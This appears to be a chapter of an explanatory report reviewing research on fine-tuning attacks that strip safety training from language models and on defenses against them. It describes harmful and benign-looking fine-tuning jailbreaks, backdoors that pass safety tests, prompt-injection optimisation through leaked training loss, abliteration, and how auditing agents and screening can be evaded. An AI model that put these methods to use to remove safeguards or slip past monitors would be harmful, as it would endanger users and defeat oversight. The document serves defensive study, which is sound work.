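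OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update within days because the change affected so many conversations that OpenAI soon noticed. If an attacker changed only what a chatbot tells people about one small company, hardly anyone would be able to notice.

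## Fine-tuning services for closed models

Unlike someone who rates a chatbot's answers, a customer of a fine-tuning service changes only a private copy of the model, but that copy may lose its safeguards. Chatbots refuse to help with crimes because their developers trained them to refuse, and further training can undo that training. Stanford HAI notes in a policy brief that selling fine-tuning therefore brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

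### What customers control and what they get back

OpenAI's customers can supply example answers, pairs of better and worse answers for training with DPO, or a grader for reinforcement fine-tuning. In 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed three models from the GPT-4.1 family for training on example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists safety, accuracy and style among the qualities a grader can reward, so the customer also decides how much to reward safety.

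Fine-tuning services differ in which training settings they let users choose. In 2023, OpenAI let users fine-tuning GPT-3.5 choose only the number of epochs (passes through the dataset). Google's interface for its Gemini models later let users choose the learning rate and batch size as well.

When the job is finished, the customer can send prompts to the private copy and read its answers. Google's interface also returned the training loss for every step, so that customers could see whether the training was working. The customer can't see the weights or the data from the model's earlier training. The provider may also not disclose its procedures. Google, for example, didn't document how it calculated the loss.

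### Tests on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, called this access "gray-box" because it falls between the two extremes researchers usually assumed: full access to a model's weights and access only to text generation. They tested three features that OpenAI had recently added to GPT-4: fine-tuning, calling outside functions, and searching uploaded documents. Their main result is that fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones can remove core safeguards, but the two numbers come from different tests.

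The 100-example result is about refusals. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several harmless datasets and then sent each model 520 harmful requests. An unmodified GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% | 63.7% |
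| Everyday instructions with answers | 1,000 | 1.3% | 87.1% |
| Passages from books | 10,000 | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Questions with safe answers | 100 | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| Everyday instructions and book passages | 11,000 | 80.8% | 90.0% |

Dataset size was a poor predictor of the damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 safe answers weakened GPT-4 far more than fine-tuning on 1,000 everyday instructions.

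The high rates also depend on the researchers' requests, which were worded to encourage compliance. This wording didn't work on the original GPT-4 but worked on most of the fine-tuned versions. When asked plainly, the model in the last row gave a fully harmful answer only 3.5% of the time, so fine-tuning had made it susceptible to the encouraging wording without making it harmful by default. A provider that tested this model only with plain requests would have thought it nearly safe.

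The 15 harmful examples were hostile answers to questions about Hillary Clinton, in a dataset with 2,269 harmless examples. Fine-tuning on this dataset increased the number of negative answers GPT-4 gave to 20 other questions about Clinton from one to six. With 30 hostile examples, about 1.3% of the data, all 20 answers were negative. The 15 examples therefore biased the model on one subject, but the result is only weak evidence about its safeguards in general.

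Such a bias would harm people who use a product that the customer has built on the private copy. The customer might not intend the bias. A business that fine-tunes a model on conversations with its users could pick up 15 hostile examples by accident, or because some users planted them.

Other small datasets had equally specific effects. After training on ten real email addresses, along with other data, GPT-4 gave out addresses for 20 AI researchers who weren't in the dataset. Ten were correct, including two that were hard to guess. Another 35 examples trained it to insert a chosen web address into sample code, which it did in three out of four attempts. A model trained on conspiracy theories answered only 6.6% of open-ended questions truthfully, but at least 60% when the researchers phrased the question differently. The attacks on GPT-4's other two new features needed no training. The model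 called functions with whatever inputs a user supplied, and it followed instructions hidden in the documents it was summarizing.

OpenAI's screening of training data was active throughout these tests. It rejected openly harmful datasets for GPT-4 but didn't stop most of the attacks.

Two months earlier, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) had reported similar results for GPT-3.5 and for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The paper used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and the same kind of rating by GPT-4. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50%.

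Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when the customer means no harm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most. In tests on Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the harmfulness rate further.

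Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students. The company might assume that the provider's safety training is still intact and never check. The everyday instructions in Pelrine and colleagues' table also came from Alpaca and hardly affected GPT-4, but that test used only 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning without harmful intent can therefore seriously weaken safety training, but how much depends on the model, the data and the settings.

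### Why a small update can undo refusals

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Given a harmful request, the safety-trained version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers made that version start with one of several standard refusal phrases, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned in pre-training that text beginning with a refusal normally continues as one, so safety training can succeed by teaching it little more than to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

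Fine-tuning can reverse this just as easily. For a language model, the loss on an example is

−log P(answer | prompt)

which is the sum of a separate loss for each token of the answer. Suppose the model would start a compliant answer to a harmful request only 1% of the time. The loss on that first token is −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the answer has already begun and the model gives the next token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is only 0.7. The opening tokens are the ones the model fits worst, so they produce the largest gradients, and the first few steps of fine-tuning mainly change how answers begin.

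As Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Pre-training had already taught the model about crime, so it didn't have to learn that content in those six steps.

They think the same weakness probably causes the damage from innocent fine-tuning. This is plausible, since nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows the model answering a request rather than refusing it. Their 2023 paper had suggested two other causes: the model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. These explanations are compatible.

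### Newer models

Researchers have found the same weakness in models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing and useful the answers were. Their most effective attack brought every model close to the maximum score. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked still did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so the attacker didn't have to accept a less capable model.

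Several newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, lost its safeguards much more readily than Gemini 1.5 Flash. In further tests on small open-weight models, ten harmful examples among 5,000 could be enough to remove nearly all refusals.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) tested its attack on GPT-4o and the three GPT-4.1 models in April 2026, fine-tuning each on ten harmless preference pairs, the smallest dataset OpenAI accepts. Another model then judged five answers to each of 300 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers was 55% for GPT-4.1 mini, 59% for GPT-4o, 70% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 nano. Before fine-tuning, it had been roughly 6% to 12%. No fine-tuning job cost more than $1.70. OpenAI had made some progress, since it consistently blocked one older attack on the GPT-4.1 models.

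An honest customer could do the same damage. Many customers complain that chatbots refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model to stop refusing such requests. Its refusal rate on safe requests fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 11% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to refuse less in general, which fits the idea that refusal doesn't depend much on the content of the request.

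These rates come from different requests, judges and scales, so they can't show exactly how vulnerability has changed since 2023. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size. They too found that harmless examples can damage safety training. There is no sign that better models have solved the problem. This evidence doesn't cover OpenAI's most recent models because the company never opened them to self-serve fine-tuning, a service it is now closing.

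### What the training loss gives away

Some attackers fine-tune a model only to learn about the original, and have no use for the private copy. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) did this through Google's fine-tuning interface to improve prompt injections against the original Gemini models, which other people's products rely on. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a web page, email or other material that someone asks a model to process.

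An attacker can use the loss reported by a fine-tuning service to improve a hidden instruction. The loss on an example measures how unlikely the model finds a particular answer. Suppose one version of the instruction makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer once in 1,000 attempts, and another version once in 500. Someone who can only read the model's replies would need thousands of them to notice the difference. The difference is immediately clear from the loss, which is −log 0.001 ≈ 6.9 for the first version and −log 0.002 ≈ 6.2 for the second. If a training job barely changes the weights, the loss it reports still describes the original model, so the attacker can keep whichever changes to the text lower the loss.

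Labunets and colleagues tried this with 40 prompt injections from a public benchmark. They counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the hidden instruction without warning the user. For comparison, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the reported loss.

| Version of the injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5% | 27.5% |
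| Altered using random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Altered using the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Each altered injection's success rate is the best from a long series of versions, so some improvement was likely even without useful information. The fairest measure of the leak's effect is the difference between the last two rows, about 21 percentage points for each model. When tried on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 80% of the altered injections worked, but those from the random search did about as well, so the leak made little difference there.

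The attack was weakest when the hidden instruction tried to send the user to a fake password page, succeeding in only about 10% to 20% of cases. It was also slow, since each injection took 90 training jobs, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But it was very cheap, because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google stopped accepting extremely low learning rates, so a job now has to change the model noticeably. It also set a minimum batch size of four, so that customers can't match a reported loss to a single example.

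Such restrictions hurt honest customers, who use the loss to decide when to stop training and which settings to try next. Lower learning rates often make training more stable, and the best rate depends on the size of the dataset, so Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting settings will work as a general solution. Google's changes seem a reasonable compromise, because customers still get a loss and nobody who wants a customized model needs a learning rate so low that the model hardly learns. Withholding the loss altogether would hurt customers much more, because they would have to finish training and test each model to find out whether training had gone wrong.

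### Screening the data

A provider's most obvious defense against misuse is to inspect the data customers upload. Microsoft does this automatically on its fine-tuning service. If the data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft names the kinds of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm. It doesn't charge for the failed job. Naming the kinds of harm helps honest customers fix their data, but it also gives attackers more information than a plain rejection would. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that OpenAI and Amazon (which offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku) screened training data, while Google's business platform, Vertex AI, did not.

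Early screening was weak even against openly harmful data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests and their harmful answers through three standard moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Another flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and the third flagged 6% and 27%. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so a better check was already possible in 2023. Screening also requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which may be private or commercially valuable.

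Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defense that judges training examples or conversations one at a time can't catch every attack, however good its screening. Providers therefore need to judge the dataset as a whole, the account that submitted it and the finished model.

Inspecting the whole dataset has limits too. Yoon and colleagues argue that their ten preference pairs look just like what an honest customer might submit to reduce unnecessary refusals. If so, the provider could not determine the customer's intentions from the data and would have to find out how the training changed the model.

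### Adding safety examples

A provider can also add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to every fine-tuning job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. With 100 harmful examples and no safety examples, the harmfulness rate was 91.8%. Adding 10 safety examples lowered it to 72.1%, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%.

This is a cheap and useful measure, but it didn't restore the original rate of 1.8%. It also helped less against accidental damage. With Alpaca, 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. An attacker who writes the rest of the dataset may be able to outweigh the provider's examples, while an honest customer may find that the model refuses more than they would like. (The next section covers training methods that make safeguards harder to remove.)

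### Testing the finished model

Microsoft also tests each fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. This can catch damage from data that looks harmless, whether or not the customer intended it. The test works only if its requests bring out the harmful behavior, and they may not if the model has a backdoor. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary test requests and 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger.

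Strict tests can also block honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses complained that OpenAI's safety tests had started rejecting the fine-tuned models. The customer retrained with an earlier dataset and the same settings, and the new model failed too, although the original had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but customers can do little about them without knowing what the tests contain.

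### Auditing agents

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to investigate fine-tuning jobs as a human would, by reading the training data, forming a theory about what the customer was trying to do, and questioning the finished model based on that theory. The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and write small programs. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and adapt the test to its theory. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

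They had the agent audit eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. None of the malicious datasets contained examples that ordinary screening would catch. The provider treats a job as malicious if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The table gives the share of malicious-job audits that scored above the threshold at three false-alarm rates.

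| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits reviewed by a further agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test did poorly by itself because many of the altered models misbehave only when questioned in the right way. The agent learned what to try by reading the data. Summaries helped it find a few bad examples in a large dataset, which sampling would probably have missed.

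More tools didn't always help. With all of them, the detection rate depended heavily on a single false alarm. There were 100 audits of harmless jobs, so one false alarm is a rate of 1%. Raising the threshold to avoid it cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Having another agent review ten audits gave much steadier results, presumably because one agent's mistake then mattered less, but this takes more than ten times as many audits.

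Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless job trained the model on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and the resulting model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Alpaca, another of the harmless datasets, can also weaken safeguards, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found. Such an alarm is an error if the provider wants to identify malicious customers, because the customer is innocent, but it is useful if the provider wants to keep unsafe models out of use. In that case, the provider could offer to repair the model instead of closing the account.

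A 1% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which ten are malicious. At the rates for all tools, the agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. The provider would need people to review the alarms, and would still miss four or five attackers. The real rate could be quite different, since five harmless jobs can't represent everything that customers do.

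Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often escape detection. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed. Models much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 are now available and would probably make better auditors, though this test can't show how much better.

### Using what only the provider can see

The auditing agent had no access to the model's internals, but a provider does, and Egler and colleagues expect that using this access would improve detection. *CANARY* (2026) examines hidden states, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. According to *CANARY*, harmful fine-tuning changes these numbers before the model's answers become harmful, even when only 1% to 5% of the examples are harmful. The check runs a set of prompts through the network twice, without generating answers or needing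 examples labeled as harmful. This would take much less computation than an agent's investigation, so a provider could run the check on every job and use agents only for suspicious ones.

Providers can also see what an account does over time. The attack on Gemini needed 90 training jobs for a single injection. Labunets and colleagues say that Google couldn't have distinguished one of these jobs from an honest one. But without reading any of the data, a provider could notice that a customer was starting dozens of jobs and hardly using the resulting models, which is unusual. As with spam filters, an attacker could spread the work over several accounts to avoid detection.

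Combining these checks makes more sense than using only the best one. Li and colleagues found that a defense designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another. Murphy and colleagues advise providers to assume that customers can remove every safeguard. Before offering a model for fine-tuning, a provider would test how much serious harm it could do without safeguards, and would not offer it if the harm was too great. This would deny honest customers the most capable models, but it is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on recognizing the attacker.

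## Making a model resist harmful fine-tuning

If providers could train a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails, they would not have to assume that customers can remove every safeguard. Researchers have tried to do this for both fine-tuning services and open-weight models. The provider of a fine-tuning service runs the training, so it can prepare the model beforehand, change how the model learns from the customer's data, and repair it afterward. The developer of an open-weight model can only prepare it beforehand, because the developer cannot make people who download the weights run a defense.

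### Preparing the model

A harmful fine-tuning attack lowers the harmful loss, L_harm, the model's loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Early defenses tried to make the model's refusals less sensitive to this training. Vaccine perturbs the network's activations while teaching it to refuse, so that its refusals survive similar changes during later fine-tuning. Booster simulates one harmful gradient step and penalizes the model according to how much that step lowers L_harm.

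Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, extend Booster's idea. They measure how much an attacker could gain from a small change to the weights θ:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ

Suppose the harmful loss is 4. If a small change to the weights could bring it down to 2, L_sharp is 2, and an attacker would make fast progress. If the lowest loss a small change can reach is 3.9, L_sharp is 0.1. Checking every nearby set of weights is impossible, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the lowest nearby loss by taking one gradient step of length ρ.

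Before offering the model to customers, the provider trains it to minimize

L_align(θ) + λ × L_sharp(θ) + μ × L_refusal(θ′)

L_align is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. Keeping it low keeps the harmful loss high. The second term flattens the harmful loss around the current weights, so that harmful examples produce small gradients. In the third term, θ′ is the model after a simulated harmful step, and L_refusal is its loss on standard refusals. This term trains the model to keep refusing after an attack begins. λ and μ weight the second and third terms. With a fixed λ, the second term amounts to Booster. Antibody recalculates λ at every step and sets it to zero when the refusal training is already flattening the loss enough.

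Small gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody also changes the customer's training job. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a standard refusal:

r = log [π(answer | request) / π(refusal | request)]

It then gives example i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where the sum covers the whole batch and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Take a batch of two examples with τ = 1. If the harmless answer is ten times as likely as a refusal and the harmful answer is a tenth as likely, the weights are 10/10.1 ≈ 0.99 and 0.1/10.1 ≈ 0.01. The model hardly learns from the harmful example.

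Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school math problems. For the harmful score in the table, the model answered 699 malicious requests, and the score is the share of its answers that a moderation model flagged. The last column averages the results for math and three other tasks.

| Defense | Harmful score (math) | Math accuracy | Harmful score (four tasks) |
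|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% | 33.6% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 7.0% |

Here, the model did better at math with Antibody than without a defense. The flattening term alone raised accuracy to 16.0% and cut the harmful score to 13.0%. Adding the example weights cut the harmful score further, to 4.4%, but lowered accuracy to 13.8%. Antibody also brought the harmful score below 1% on two newer models, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

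Antibody did much worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions from AlpacaEval. The harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% without a defense and 11.4% with Lisa, a defense that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. Those runs made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, but the extra passes probably don't fully explain the result, because Antibody kept the score below 10% on math even after 100 passes. General instructions may be harder than math problems to tell apart from harmful requests. The weaker result matters because many customers want a general assistant.

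### Constraining the fine-tuning

A provider can also leave the original model unchanged and add a penalty to the customer's training job. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases this penalty on attention. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on the others. In many heads, a large share of the attention goes to a single token, usually the first, even if it means little. This token is called an attention sink.

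For each head h, the sink value αₕ is the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink. Liu and colleagues calculate it for harmful requests with compliant answers and for harmful requests with refusals, and take the difference:

dₕ = αₕ(compliant) − αₕ(refusal)

If the sink gets 60% of the attention in the first case and 50% in the second, dₕ is 0.1. Surgery trains the model to minimize

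f(w) + λ × average over all heads of max(0, dₕ)

where f is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. Heads with a positive difference add to the penalty, and the rest add nothing. The provider has to supply its own harmful examples and refusals to calculate the difference.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest math problems. Surgery reduced the harmful score from 27.6% to 8.9% and raised math accuracy from 64.7% to 68.5%. It also helped when none of the data was harmful, reducing the score from 15.1% to 5.5%. Surgery added about three minutes of computing time to an 11-minute job.

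Surgery's effect on useful learning varied with the model. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the harmful score from 27.3% to 8.2% and left accuracy at about 77%. Another defense, AsFT, reached 82.5% accuracy with a harmful score of 12.8%, so a provider might reasonably choose either. Surgery also failed when the learning rate was ten times higher, with the harmful score rising to 23.3% and math accuracy falling to 6.2%. Accuracy was almost as low without a defense, so honest customers have no reason to want such a rate, and a provider could forbid it.

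Surgery's effectiveness is better supported than the explanation for it. Liu and colleagues argue that heads with a positive difference help the model learn harmful behavior. But in one of their tests, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to half increased the number of such heads only from 553 to 580. The paper also contradicts itself about what happened when they switched off the positive heads. According to one passage, the model became more harmful, but according to a figure caption and the rest of the argument, it became less harmful.

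Antibody and Surgery were built for datasets that mix openly harmful examples with ordinary ones. Neither paper tested harmless-looking data like Yoon and colleagues' ten preference pairs. Antibody's weights would probably do little against such data, since they depend on the model's tendency to refuse the bad examples.

### Repairing the model afterward

A provider that repairs finished models doesn't need to anticipate how the customer will train them. One approach, Safe LoRA, discards the part of the fine-tuning that moves the model away from safe behavior. As *Q-realign* (2026) describes it, Safe LoRA projects the weights added by LoRA onto a subspace associated with safety training. If Δ is the change made by fine-tuning, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, a projection replaces Δ with

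Δ_safe = U Uᵀ Δ

For example, if the change is (3, 4) and the only safe direction is (1, 0), the projection keeps (3, 0) and discards (0, 4). The customer loses anything they wanted that was in the discarded part.

Antidote scores individual weights by how much they contribute to harmful behavior and removes those with the highest scores. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), this restores safety with minimal loss of usefulness. *Q-realign* combines restoring safety with quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs fewer resources to run.

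The provider can also retrain the model to refuse harmful requests. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several training methods and found that DPO usually restored safety best, though it made the model less useful. DPO was not the best method for models that had lost their safeguards through LoRA training. Deliberately compromised models were especially hard to repair.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) objects that repair requires the provider to know which models or examples are compromised, and that providers rarely do. A provider could instead repair every model, but this would make honest customers' models less useful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* also found signs that retraining a model whose safeguards are already robust can make it less safe. Repair therefore seems most useful when combined with a test that identifies damaged models, such as the audits described in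 the previous section.

### Open-weight models under longer training

With an open-weight model, only the preparation stage of a defense remains. Antibody, for instance, loses its weighting of training examples, because an attacker has no reason to apply it.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 defenses of this kind and sorted them by goal. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The others let it learn but try to make it lose its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

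Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the 15 defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They attacked with ordinary fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples, making three passes through the data (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates. The fine-tuned models then answered 1,000 new harmful requests. A judge model rated the usefulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

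The model's harmfulness score rose in all 72 runs with a defense, by an average of 0.37. The defenses made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528. A successful attack did not always reduce the model's general ability. When Llama-2 was defended with Vaccine and trained at the highest learning rate, its harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on general tests rose from 45% to 54%.

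The one clear exception was a defense called VAA, which kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 but had already lowered the model's general accuracy from 66% to 43% before any attack. On Qwen3, harmfulness did rise under VAA, and accuracy fell from 46% to 26%. An attacker might have little use for a harmful model with such low accuracy, so measuring harmfulness alone can make a defense look worse than it is.

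Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to how these defenses represent the attacker. The training objective has to include a stand-in for a future attack, and that stand-in is always limited. It may be a change of bounded size, a short simulated attack, the model's current internal representations, or a learned link between harmful training and the loss of useful abilities. Antibody's L_sharp, for instance, covers only weights within a distance ρ. An attacker can keep training until the model has left the region the defense was built for, and nothing enforces the defense after release. Training the defense for longer doesn't solve this, because the attacker chooses how many steps to take afterward.

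The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general ability, but not whether each model had left its protected region when its defense failed. They also ran each setting only once, on a single dataset. Training stopped after three passes, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under longer training.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

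An attacker who has the weights may not need to train the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) mainly studies two defenses that Zloczower and colleagues reviewed but didn't test. TAR simulates multi-step attacks and trains the model to prefer refusing after them. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and useful tasks point in opposite directions, so learning one damages the other.

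Kuo and colleagues tried two known attacks, prefilling and abliteration. Prefilling supplies the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, which exploits the fact that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection for which a judge model rated an answer harmful from at least one of 96 versions of the edit.

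| Defense | Success with no attack | Success with abliteration | General knowledge score before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

Prefilling alone was much weaker, succeeding 6% of the time against SEAM and 9% against TAR. TAR held up best against abliteration, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 20 points. Its resistance was also inconsistent, since abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in a separate set of runs with the same base model and collection of requests.

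Counting the best of 96 attempts overstates how well a single edit works. When Kuo and colleagues used other requests to choose one edit in advance, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR. But an attacker with the weights can make unlimited attempts, so the best-of-96 figures fairly reflect the risk from a patient attacker.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the defenses fail because the model still has the harmful knowledge it gained in pre-training, and an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. They propose a partial remedy, ART, which simulates abliteration during training. On Gemma-3-1B, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of harmless requests. ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning. With ART and TAR combined on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration.

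The two sets of tests overlap only on Vaccine and Booster. Zloczower and colleagues left out TAR, SEAM, RepNoise and Antibody, though they point out that earlier researchers had overturned the results for TAR and RepNoise by changing details such as the random seed. Kuo and colleagues included RepNoise, but not Antibody or VAA. Neither team tested the full version of Antibody or Surgery, which both need a provider to control the training. The failures on open-weight models are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would work in a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the number of steps and keep customers from editing the weights.

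### Leaving out the knowledge

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. With the methods above, the model refuses to help with a crime but is still able to. If the model never learned the relevant facts, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data to keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons, and measured this knowledge with a public set of relatively harmless questions. Their simplest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than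 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defenses added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text.

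O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The question set and related documents cost their developers more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

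Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the relevant passage came with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model's help.

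Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for general behavior. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, and filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, but not to insult someone or comply with a request. So developers can't rely on filtering to keep a model polite after release.

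### How much resistance filtering adds

Later results suggest that the resistance depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out 20% of the training data. A model with about a billion weights trained on the filtered data needed only 100,000 tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. That is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. A model may get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it can answer difficult questions. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the one filtered in *Deep Ignorance*, so more of it is likely to remain after filtering.

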